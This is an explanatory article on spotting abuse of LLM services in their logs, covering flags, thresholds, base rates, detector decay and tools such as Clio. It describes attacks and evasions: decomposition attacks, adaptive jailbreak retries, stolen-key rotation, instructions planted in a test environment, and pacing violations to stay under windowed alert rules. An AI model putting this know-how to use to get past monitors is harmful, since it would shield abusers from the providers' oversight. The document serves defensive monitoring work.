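# Detecting attacks in the logs of LLM services without blocking legitimate users

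## What attacks on an LLM service look like in its logs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run these models on their own computers and sell access to them. Some customers type into a chat page, while others use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The providers keep logs of who connected, what they asked for and what the service did. Each entry records an event, such as a request, a filter decision, a tool call, a login or a payment.

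Most logged events come from people writing code, letters and homework. Providers search for the few that come from people breaking into networks, running frauds, copying the model or spending someone else's money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail for a thorough assessment.

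### The path of a request

When a user opens an account, the provider records the creation time, email address and payment method, and later the network address of each login. Software that uses the API also needs a key, a long secret string sent with every request, which the provider uses to identify whom to bill. The key proves only that the sender has it, so a thief's requests look as valid as the owner's.

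An input filter then checks the request. The filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, classifiers assign harmful text a category and a severity level, which Microsoft later uses to search for patterns of abuse. The LLM then answers or refuses. The logs for this step include the number of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure use, and the text itself if the provider stores it.

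An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, so its answer may be only an intermediate step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a loop in which, at each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is an instruction to another program such as a search engine or a mailbox. The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the loop repeats. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path through such an application into eight stages, and the middle stages, where the model consults documents and calls tools, can repeat. One sentence from a user may therefore produce dozens of events that the user never sees.

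The output filter runs last and checks the model's answer. A check on the request alone can finish before the model starts to write, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, but a check on the answer must either hold the text back or let the user read the beginning before the filter can block it. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI describes holding back the text for users who may be breaking its policies, until further checks pass. Anthropic's classifiers examine answers "before or after delivery", according to its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). An answer flagged in the log may therefore still have reached the user.

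### The main kinds of hostile activity

Hostile use takes several forms, and each tends to leave its own pattern of events.

- A jailbreak attempt is a prompt written to get the model to break its own rules. The usual trace is a refusal or a filter hit, then several rewordings of the same request.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model treats them as the user's wishes. The trace is an innocent request, an odd passage in a retrieved document and perhaps a tool call that nobody asked for.
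- A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look permissible, and the attacker combines the answers outside the service. Filters mark few of these requests; the trace is a set of ordinary questions that fit one harmful purpose.
- Help with cyberattacks follows the course of an intrusion: questions about a target, then work on tools, then the processing of data that belongs to someone else.
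- Illicit distillation is the covert, large-scale collection of a model's answers to train another model without permission. It shows up as very many similar requests from many accounts, over 151 million exchanges in the largest campaign that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes.
- Use of a stolen key appears as a change of habits: new network addresses, new hours and new subjects on a key whose owner had been predictable.
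- Resource abuse overloads the service or runs up a bill through oversized requests, endless loops or storms of tool calls. Token counts jump while the content filters find nothing to mark.

In attacks that use prompt injection or stolen keys, the account in the log can belong to the victim. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a scenario in which an analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a link. Text hidden in the link makes the summary misleading, though the analyst typed nothing unsafe. According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives the thief something to resell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. One politically motivated hacker rotated among stolen keys so that his traffic blended with their owners'. In such cases, blocking the account punishes the victim,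 even when the provider has correctly recognised an attack.

Attackers also combine these methods in multi-vector attacks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that obtained an AI vendor's keys by planting instructions in the vendor's automated test environment. The group then switched to those keys for its intrusion attempts against that vendor and others.

### Why judging each request alone fails

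A stateless filter judges each request without any memory of earlier ones. Even an accurate stateless filter can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 99 of every 100 jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 attempts, it is above 99%. Real attempts are not independent. Some rewordings fail for the same reason as earlier ones, which helps the defender, but attackers also learn from what passes. Anthropic reports that one lab sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The service rejected the vast majority, and the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

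Sun and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by learning this way. Their simulated attacker saw only whether each request was allowed or blocked, and shifted its effort toward whatever had passed before. It succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker with a fixed approach. Keeping a log preserves the failed attempts as evidence for the defender, whereas a stateless filter discards them. Logging doesn't fully solve the problem, because the simulated attacker could also use identities that the service couldn't link.

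Attackers who keep retrying at least produce refusals in the log. Other harm is visible only when someone reads the requests together, because each request may reveal little on its own, as in the following invented log.

| Line | Time | Event on account A-4417 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:02 | New account, prepaid card | Payment clears |
| 2 | Mon 09:15 | Request: which software do a certain haulage firm's job adverts mention? | Answer |
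| 3 | Mon 09:31 | Request: summarise the maker's notes on last month's security update for the firm's remote-login product | Answer |
| 4 | Mon 09:40 | Request: what could an outsider do on a server that lacks the update? | Low-severity flag, refusal |
| 5 | Mon 09:44 | Request: the same question, as an exercise for trainee administrators | Answer |
| 6 | Tue 02:10 | Login from another country | Login succeeds |
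| 7 | Tue 02:26 | Request: write a helpdesk email asking staff to sign in again after an update | Answer |
| 8 | Tue 04:51 | Request: sort an exported mailbox by sender and list the attachments about invoices | Answer |

Job seekers ask about job adverts, administrators read update notes, and helpdesks do send emails like that one, so lines like these can be innocent on their own. Together, they suggest someone who studied a company's software, found a weakness, got round a refusal, wrote a message that could collect passwords and, by early morning, had a mailbox to search. They would also fit a contractor whom the haulage firm had hired to install the update and move its mail, and who flew abroad on Monday night. An analyst could not tell from the eight lines alone which explanation is right.

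In published cases, too, individual requests or sessions can look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. His questions to ChatGPT included the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Anthropic found someone buying for Russian defence customers, using price enquiries and tender documents that "seem individually mundane". It also found a weapons cell in Yemen that split its work so that no single session revealed the aim.

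Brown and colleagues also tested decomposition on fifty multiple-choice biosecurity questions, chosen because models with strong safeguards refuse them. The attacker used a small model without safeguards to split the questions and assemble the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Guessing accounts for part of the 50.6% because the questions are multiple-choice, but decomposition evidently works by avoiding refusals, since GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the harmless-looking fragments and almost none of the original questions.

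Sun and colleagues broke 91 tasks that LLMs refuse into 365 pieces of functionality and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces. When an attacker and an ordinary programmer need the same piece, nothing in the request itself distinguishes them, so a better classifier of individual requests would not help. Any difference lies in the surrounding requests and in who receives the answers.

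### Flags, alerts and mistakes

Line 4 of the invented log has a flag, which marks a single event that a classifier or rule has automatically identified as suspicious. An alert is a notice that an account or group of accounts needs a decision. A provider might write a rule that raises an alert when a flag, a successful rewording and a login from a new country occur within 24 hours. Account A-4417 would trigger this rule. If the contractor is the one using the account, the alert is a false positive, which is a flag, alert or block applied to legitimate use.

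Precision is the share of alerts that point to attackers. If a rule flags fifty accounts and ten belong to attackers, its precision is 20%. The base rate is the share of all users or requests that are hostile. When the base rate is very low, most alerts can point to innocent people even if the classifier is rarely wrong.

A service sees accounts, which often don't correspond one to one with actors, the people or groups behind them. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was building an armed drone swarm, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Another account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Grouping requests wrongly can cause harm in two ways, as Sun and colleagues note. The service can miss an attack spread over several histories, and unrelated users merged into one history can look harmful and lose access.

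### Legitimate users who resemble attackers

Attackers are rare, and some of the users who most resemble them are legitimate. A provider can tolerate blocking only a small fraction of benign traffic, so a monitor's catch rate is nearly meaningless without its false-positive rate, the share of benign use it wrongly flags. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore judges a monitor by the share of attacks it catches at a chosen false-positive rate.

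Security researchers can look like attackers in the logs because they study the same weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI warns API customers that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work because it is still calibrating them.

Legitimate biologists are even harder to distinguish from attackers. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to work on venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or poisons. Its classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep known weapons from novices. The company concludes that no classifier can reliably determine intent in such fields, and favours trusted-access programmes, which give verified professionals looser safeguards. Even a narrow search can bring in a lot of innocent work. Anthropic searched thirty days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions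 and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Novelists get flagged because attackers pose as them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to get past a lock and asks for a scene in which a character enters a restricted room without the key. They suggest measuring how far a request is from everyday queries. A real crime writer's request would presumably be just as far from them, so the measure can identify unusual requests but not the intent behind them.

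### Who does the monitoring

The model provider has the widest view because it sees the accounts, payments and requests of all its customers. But it often cannot identify the people who use products built by its API customers, because their requests arrive through the customer's key. OpenAI asks API customers to attach a safety identifier to each request, which its *Safety best practices* describes as a string unique to each user, made by scrambling a username or email address. Without this identifier, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation for one person's behaviour. A provider also sees only the requests sent to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that actors may use different models at different points in their work, and Anthropic found a platform for virologists that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

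The API customer knows its end users better than the provider does, because it signed them up, but it sees only activity in its own product. Some providers help customers look for abuse. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a panel that counts potentially abusive users over time if the customer sends user information with its requests.

A company monitoring its own staff's use of AI tools has a different job, which Microsoft (2026) describes as reconstructing what happened and what data the tools accessed, then deciding whether the activity was normal use, a policy violation or a sign of an active threat. The employee may well be the target, as with the analyst and the hidden text. The company should be able to identify the user and their job for most accounts, though TechInformed notes that some AI activity is hard to tie to a named user.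 For account A-4417, that information would be more useful than any classifier score, because the contractor's employer could check the work order and the plane ticket, which are not in the provider's log.

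## What to record and how to score each event

A provider has no work order to check, so it must judge account A-4417 from its own log. It cannot recover details it did not log. The table shows an invented record for line 4 of that account's history, the question about an unpatched server that received a low-severity flag and a refusal.

| Field | Value for line 4 | What it makes possible later |
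|---|---|---|
| Time | Mon 09:40:17 | Putting events in order and measuring the gaps between them |
| Account | A-4417 | Reading one account's history as a whole |
| Organisation | None, personal account | Comparing an employee's use with that of colleagues |
| Key | None, browser login | Revoking one stolen key and sparing the rest |
| Session | S-0092 | Separating one conversation from the next |
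| End-user identifier | None, account holder is the user | Finding one person among an API customer's users |
| Network address | Pseudonym N-58E1, plus country | Noticing a move, such as the foreign login in line 6 |
| Payment reference | P-77C1, in place of the card number | Finding other accounts that share the card |
| Classifier | Cyber misuse, version 12 | Comparing scores from before and after an update |
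| Score | 0.43 | Trying a different threshold on old events |
| Thresholds in force | Flag at 0.40, block at 0.80 | Working out why the filter acted as it did |
| Filter decision | Flagged, passed to the model | Counting flags, and finding wrongful ones |
| Model's response | Refusal | Spotting a reworded request soon afterwards |
| Tool calls | None | Tracing what an agent did as well as what it wrote |
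| Text | Pointer to a separate store, with a deletion date | Human review, and scoring by a newer classifier |

The key needs its own field because one account can have several keys. Anthropic describes an attacker who used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If a provider logs only the account, the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's, and the provider can stop the thief only by cutting off the owner too.

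The record of an agent's tool call should include the tool's name, what the model sent to it and which document the model had just read. In a prompt injection the instruction comes from the document, so a reviewer may need to know which document it was to clear the user.

### Scores and blocked requests

A classifier usually produces a number, which the filter compares with a threshold. Suppose the reworded question in line 5 scored 0.38, just under the flagging threshold of 0.40. A log that stores only yes or no would record it the same way as a harmless request. If the log also stores the score, an analyst can see two near-identical questions four minutes apart, one just above the threshold and one just below.

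A provider can also work out how a different threshold would have performed on old traffic, but only if it stored the scores as well as the flags. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector that caught 98.0% of jailbreaks when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of benign prompts, and 95.8% when allowed to wrongly flag only 0.1%. Suppose a service with similar rates receives a million legitimate requests and a thousand jailbreaks in a day. The looser threshold produces 980 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so about 9% of flags are right. The stricter threshold produces 958 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so about 49% are right. With the stricter threshold, the provider misses 22 more jailbreaks but wrongly flags 9,000 fewer legitimate requests.

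The chance that a request with a score of 0.8 is hostile depends on how common attacks are in the service's traffic, and it can be far below 80%. About one prompt in six in the *JailbreaksOverTime* data is a jailbreak, which is odds of roughly 1 to 5. If a well-calibrated classifier trained on that mix gives a prompt 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the prompt's wording has multiplied the odds by about 20. On a live service where one request in a thousand is hostile, the same wording raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 20 to 999, a chance of 2%. Scores are good for ranking requests, but a provider has to learn from its own reviewed cases how often requests in each score range are attacks.

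Blocked and refused requests belong in the log along with served ones. In the log of account A-4417, line 5 looks like an exercise for trainee administrators if line 4 is missing. Blocked requests are also the only record of legitimate users whom the filter wrongly stopped, so a provider that discards them can't count these errors.

### Telling an API customer's users apart

A writing app might have 20,000 users who each make ten requests a day through one shared key. If the provider's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests, the key collects about 200 flags on an ordinary day, and chance typically moves that figure up or down by about 14. If one hostile user then sends 15 requests and the classifier flags them all, the total rises to about 215, which is not unusual. But if each request carries an identifier for the person behind it, the log shows 15 flags on one user in a day, whereas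 an ordinary user of the app would collect one flag every hundred days on average.

The provider may still notice the abuse, for instance because one request is plainly dangerous. But without identifiers it can't tell which user sent the request, so it must either tolerate the abuse or block a business with thousands of innocent users.

OpenAI's safety identifier is meant to solve this problem, but OpenAI only recommends it and does not require it. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, it replaces the older "user" field, and a product can send a session ID instead for people who try it without logging in. OpenAI also issues warnings and deactivation notices for individual identifiers, and customers can route these notices to their own investigators or support staff. Anthropic has an optional "user_id" field, which it may use to help detect abuse. In its developer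 documentation, Anthropic asks customers to use a random identifier, a hash or some other opaque value, and not to include a name, email address or phone number.

Both companies ask for a pseudonym, a value that stays the same for one person without revealing who it is. OpenAI suggests hashing, which scrambles a value in a way that is hard to reverse, but anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The API customer can prevent this by mixing a secret of its own into the hash or by giving each user a random number instead.

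The identifier also has to be stable. If a session ID changes whenever a visitor comes back, as it may, the provider can use it to tell people apart within a day but not to track what one person did over a month. The provider also has to trust the identifiers the customer sends, since it can't check that two of them belong to two people.

Some businesses reach the model through a gateway, a company that passes requests on to several providers, and the identifier then has to pass through the gateway too. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that requests without an identifier share a single identity for the whole account, so a block that one end user triggers can affect everyone. When a provider requires an identifier, OpenRouter uses the customer's value to compute a hashed identifier and never forwards the original. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* gives code for attaching an identifier to requests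 sent through Vercel's gateway.

### How detectors decay

Even when every field is recorded, the meaning of a score changes over time because attackers change their wording while the classifier stays the same. Measuring this change requires dated examples of both attacks and ordinary use. Piet and colleagues assembled such a dataset, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

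About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers drew ten for each day. They drew half in proportion to their votes, to imitate novices who pick what is popular, and half in proportion to how fast their votes were rising, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. Another 900 came from online forums, after the researchers found that many entries in an existing collection weren't general-purpose jailbreaks. The benign prompts are real requests from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. The attack data is therefore partly a simulation of what people would have used.

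*JailbreaksOverTime* found that a detector trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The lowest score among each day's jailbreaks fell gradually, and the decline was visible before the miss rate became serious. A provider could watch for the same decline in its own log if it had stored scores and confirmed some of the attacks.

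Retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. The researchers compared the fixed detector with two that they retrained every week. They trained one on correct human labels and the other on the labels that its current version assigned to the week's prompts, a method they call self-training. With false positives held at 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and both retrained detectors caught 99.7%. Self-training needed no human labelling after the first month.

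Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly and the classifier started from a full month of good labels. With only a week of labels, it could not reach 0.1% false positives. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of attacks with weekly retraining. Retraining every two months caught 95.5%, no better than never retraining. Training on only the most uncertain half of the data to save money lowered the catch rate at 1% false positives from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the fixed detector. A provider that deletes most of its text quickly may have a similar problem.

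Unfamiliar attacks were a much larger weakness. The researchers tried two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from their data, and the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers. A slower method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It starts from requests that received a harmful answer, separates the apparent jailbreak from the question inside it, and checks whether the same wording also gets a test model to answer other forbidden questions. The need to identify harmful answers is another reason to log the answer along with the request. Active monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts, ten times the rate of the strictest setting above, so its results are better suited to analysts looking for new attack methods than to automatic blocking.

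These results cover single-message jailbreaks from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. That assumption looks weaker now. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. That case involved malware, not jailbreaks, but attackers who automated their prompts in the same way could change them much faster than people on the 2023 forums did. A classifier retrained on its own labels would then be trained on attacks it had mislabeled as harmless.

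### How long to keep the record

Review and retraining both need the text of requests, most of which comes from legitimate users. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used a model to check 5,000 conversations with Claude for private information, defined as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the conversations contained some.

The retention period, after which a provider deletes a record, limits how far back an investigation can go. If an attacker uses a stolen key for three weeks and the provider discovers the theft on the last day, a seven-day retention period leaves only the final third of the activity. The record of the first login from an unfamiliar address is gone. Keeping records for thirty days would preserve all of the activity, but the provider would also hold every other customer's requests for more than four times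 as long.

A provider can reduce this trade-off by deleting the text early and keeping the rest of the record for longer. Times, scores and filter decisions take up little space and reveal less about a person than the text does, though a run of high scores for self-harm is still sensitive. After deleting the text, the provider can no longer run a better classifier over the old requests or show a wrongly banned user what the ban was for.

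Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to keep the customer's requests and answers. Businesses have good reasons to want such contracts, such as handling medical or legal files. The provider may still filter each request as it arrives, but afterwards it has no text to search for a reworded question or a task split into pieces. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with these agreements from the safety searches that Tamkin and colleagues describe. It has to rely on knowing who these customers are, which is little help if someone steals a customer's key.

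### Clio: finding patterns across many users

Even when the provider keeps the text, no team could read millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want it to. Anthropic built Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights) to let analysts see what people are doing without opening each conversation.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
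2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group, or cluster, and writes a title and short description.
4. The system sorts the clusters into broader categories, which an analyst can browse on a map or a tree.

By the estimate of Tamkin and colleagues, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

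When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the researchers found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the final descriptions. For safety work, Anthropic turns off both filters and can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. The privacy of an innocent user in a suspicious cluster then depends mostly on how few employees have access.

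Clio has found abuse that filters on single conversations would miss. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing spam. Anthropic banned the network after investigating. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it also found some networks that simple text matching would have missed.

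To measure Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics and checked whether Clio matched each one to its topic. It did so for 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 84% on a similar set of harmful topics, which is closer to what an abuse team looks for. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material and from overlap between the topics. Human reviewers also checked real conversations and found that about 3% of those in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

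These figures cover only what a conversation was about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that nobody validated the original system on judgements about behaviour or emotion, and that its descriptions tend to "assume the worst". For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Clio's instructions encourage it to name harm clearly, which helps analysts find abuse but makes a cluster's label poor evidence against any one person in it. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster. The wording of the questions also matters, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* notes that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

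Tests of the privacy protections have had mixed results. Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the cluster descriptions that Anthropic published in August 2026, and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and extracted private details in up to 65% of cases. They argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack.

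### Hierarchical summarisation: following one user

Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it is poorly suited to finding one person doing something rare. When Anthropic launched a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it monitored this feature with a method for examining one user in depth. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm that cheats advertisers, and a reviewer can't tell which from a single click.

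The method first has a model summarise each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, in a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any effect on the outside world. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on everything the user has been doing, with a harm rating and references to the exchanges that support it. Anthropic gives the model a list of known harms and tells it to report other obvious ones too. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover.

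Anthropic's reviewers compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole users "highly reliable" but publish no figure for them. Small errors in the summaries can build up in these reports. If 4% of summaries are unreliable, a report on a user with 200 exchanges draws on about eight unreliable ones, and a few invented details might make a website tester look like a fraudster.

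A human therefore checks the report before Anthropic acts on it. The reviewer opens the original requests only if the report seems to show a violation, so reviewers don't read most users' text. The reviewer then reads the exchanges the model cited and a random sample of the user's other exchanges. The random sample helps an innocent user, because the model will have cited the worst exchanges it could find.

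## Setting the point at which one user's flags raise an alert

Reviewers can examine only a few users a day, so a provider needs a rule for choosing which ones. Providers usually set a per-user threshold, which is the number, rate or score of flags at which one user's activity raises an alert. One published example is *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, a rule from Elastic, which makes software for searching security logs. The rule searches the logs of Amazon Bedrock, a service on which companies run LLMs behind filters, called guardrails, that they configure themselves. Every ten minutes, it counts the guardrail violations of the past 60 minutes for each combination of user, model and account, and it raises an alert if any count is above one.

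Two violations in an hour is a low threshold. Guardrails can block topics a company has chosen to deny, as well as violence and hate speech, so a bank customer who asks the bank's chatbot for investment advice, gets blocked and rewords the question may already have reached it. Elastic tells analysts to check that the user wasn't testing a new model or an updated guardrail, which would look the same in the log.

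Model developers publish less about their rules. Anthropic warns API customers based on "ongoing thresholds" of violations across their entire account. OpenAI emails a warning when an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, and withdraws access to the model if such requests continue past a set time, usually seven days. Neither description gives the number of flags that triggers a warning, presumably because attackers who knew it would stay just below it.

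### Windows, counts, rates and decay

Elastic's rule raises an alert when a user has more than one violation within a 60-minute window. An attacker who knows this can commit one violation every 61 minutes, or 23 a day, without ever raising an alert. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes the same weakness in early detectors of port scans, in which an attacker tries many network addresses to see which ones answer. One detector looked for any source that contacted more than 15 addresses within a fixed window, so a scanner could escape it by slowing down. A longer window catches slower attackers, but it also gives innocent users more time to collect false flags.

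How a rule counts requests can matter as much as its threshold. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* counts malformed requests in fixed blocks of time and raises an alert when one block has more than three, so it can miss four that are split between two blocks. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* labels each request with the minute it arrived but counts by user alone, so its threshold of five requests applies to the whole period searched, not to each minute.

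Decay gradually reduces the weight of each flag as it ages, whereas a window counts a flag fully until it expires. If the weight halves every seven days, a user who collects 15 flags in one day has a score of 15, then 7.5 a week later and just under one after four weeks. Because flags don't expire all at once, an attacker gains much less by waiting for a particular moment. A rate divides the number of flags by the number of requests, which matters when some users send thousands of times more requests than others.

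### A million users and a hundred attackers

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users a day and 100 of them are attackers. An ordinary user sends 20 requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. An attacker sends 50, and the classifier flags 30% of them. Assume for now that the flags are independent of each other.

If one flag raises an alert, the chance that an ordinary user triggers it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With 999,900 ordinary users, that makes about 19,800 false alerts a day. The rule catches practically all the attackers, but they account for 100 of about 19,900 alerts, so its precision is 0.5%.

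Requiring two flags reduces the alerts on innocent users to about 190 and raises precision to 35%. An ordinary user has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching three flags, so requiring three produces about one alert a day on an innocent user. The attackers average 15 flags each and nearly always reach three, so precision rises to about 99%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why the first of these rules fails. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of events raises about 100 false alarms a day, so even if it catches both intrusions, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it would have to catch every intrusion and wrongly flag only one event in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness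 depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attackers that a rule catches and *f* the share of innocent users for whom it raises an alert, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *d* is close to 1 and attackers are rare, half the alerts are right if *f* is about equal to *b*. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, the rule can raise false alerts on at most about one innocent user in 10,000 for at least half its alerts to be right. The one-flag rule raises nearly 200 times that many false alerts.

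### Why false flags fall on the same people

The three-flag rule looks nearly perfect only because the example spreads false flags evenly across users. In practice, false flags are concentrated among people whose work resembles an attack, including the security professionals OpenAI warns in *Trusted access for cyber*. OpenAI also has instructions for users whose clearly benign requests are repeatedly blocked by its filters.

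Suppose that 10,000 of the million users are specialists, such as security researchers and toxicologists, and that the classifier flags 5% of their requests. They send 20 requests a day like everyone else. The table shows how many people in each group would reach each threshold. The last column is for more careful attackers, who also send 50 requests but word them so that the classifier flags only 10%.

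| Flags needed in a day | Other innocent users | Specialists | Attackers flagged on 30% | Precision | Careful attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,611 | 6,415 | 100 | 0.4% | 99 |
| 2 | 186 | 2,642 | 100 | 3% | 97 |
| 3 | 1 | 755 | 100 | 12% | 89 |
| 4 | 0 | 159 | 100 | 39% | 75 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 100 | 97% | 38 |

Raising the threshold from one flag to three removes almost every alert on innocent users who aren't specialists, but 755 specialists still trigger an alert. Precision is 12%, compared with 99% in the earlier example, although the classifier, the rule and the attackers are the same. Specialists make up 1% of users but account for all but one of the false alerts. Over 20 working days, about 79% of specialists would trigger at least one false alert.

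A threshold of six flags a day works against attackers careless enough to collect 15, but it misses 62 of the 100 careful ones. A specialist who sends 100 requests on a busy day has the same 38% chance of reaching six flags as a careful attacker. If the provider counts flags over a week to catch slower attackers, about 7,000 of the 10,000 specialists reach six. Letting flags decay over time doesn't help much either. With a seven-day half-life, a specialist who gets one flag every day settles at a score of about 10.6, not far below the 15 of an attacker on the day of the attack.

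Repeated flags are weak evidence against someone whose legitimate work is likely to trigger them. Raising the alert threshold excludes users with few flags, but busy specialists get many. Distinguishing them from attackers requires other evidence, such as different kinds of signal in the account's history or knowledge of the person's job.

Jung and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors in real network logs. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, their detector wrongly identified 33 machines as scanners, or 1.2% of the benign machines, close to the design target of 1%. Twenty-nine of the 33 were web crawlers, which visit many addresses to build search indexes, or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users.

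False flags also cluster within a conversation. A novelist writing a poisoning scene may get a flag on every draft of the same page. Jung and colleagues limited such repetition by counting only a source's first attempt to reach each address. An LLM service could likewise count near-identical requests as one. The novelist would then have one flag, but so would an attacker who tried 15 wordings of one forbidden question. Those rewordings are often the best sign of a jailbreak attempt, so a compromise would be to give repeats less weight.

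The harm from a false alert also depends on how much of the account it affects. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI at first applied some cybersecurity checks to whole accounts, so a few suspicious requests could also affect a person's harmless ones. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. That would spare specialists much of the inconvenience, but a provider that checked only individual requests would lose the evidence that builds up over several.

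### Heavy users, rates and personal baselines

At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, a business that sends 100,000 requests a day gets about 100 false flags a day. It would trigger an alert every day under the three-flag rule, and raising the threshold above 100 to prevent this would leave every attacker in the example undetected. If Anthropic's account-wide thresholds were plain counts, large API customers would cross them in ordinary use.

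Rules based on volume have this problem by design. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* selects users with more than ten requests, a longest prompt of over 5,000 tokens and answers averaging over 500 tokens. Its risk score is the longest prompt in thousands of tokens, multiplied by the number of requests and by the average answer length divided by 500. Someone summarising 40 long reports, with prompts of up to 8,000 tokens and answers of 750, would score 8 × 40 × 1.5 = 480. The rule also requires a score above 10, but this excludes nobody, because a user who only just passes the first three tests already scores about 55. The score therefore only ranks the heaviest users first, and Elastic asks the analyst to check whether they have a business reason for their usage.

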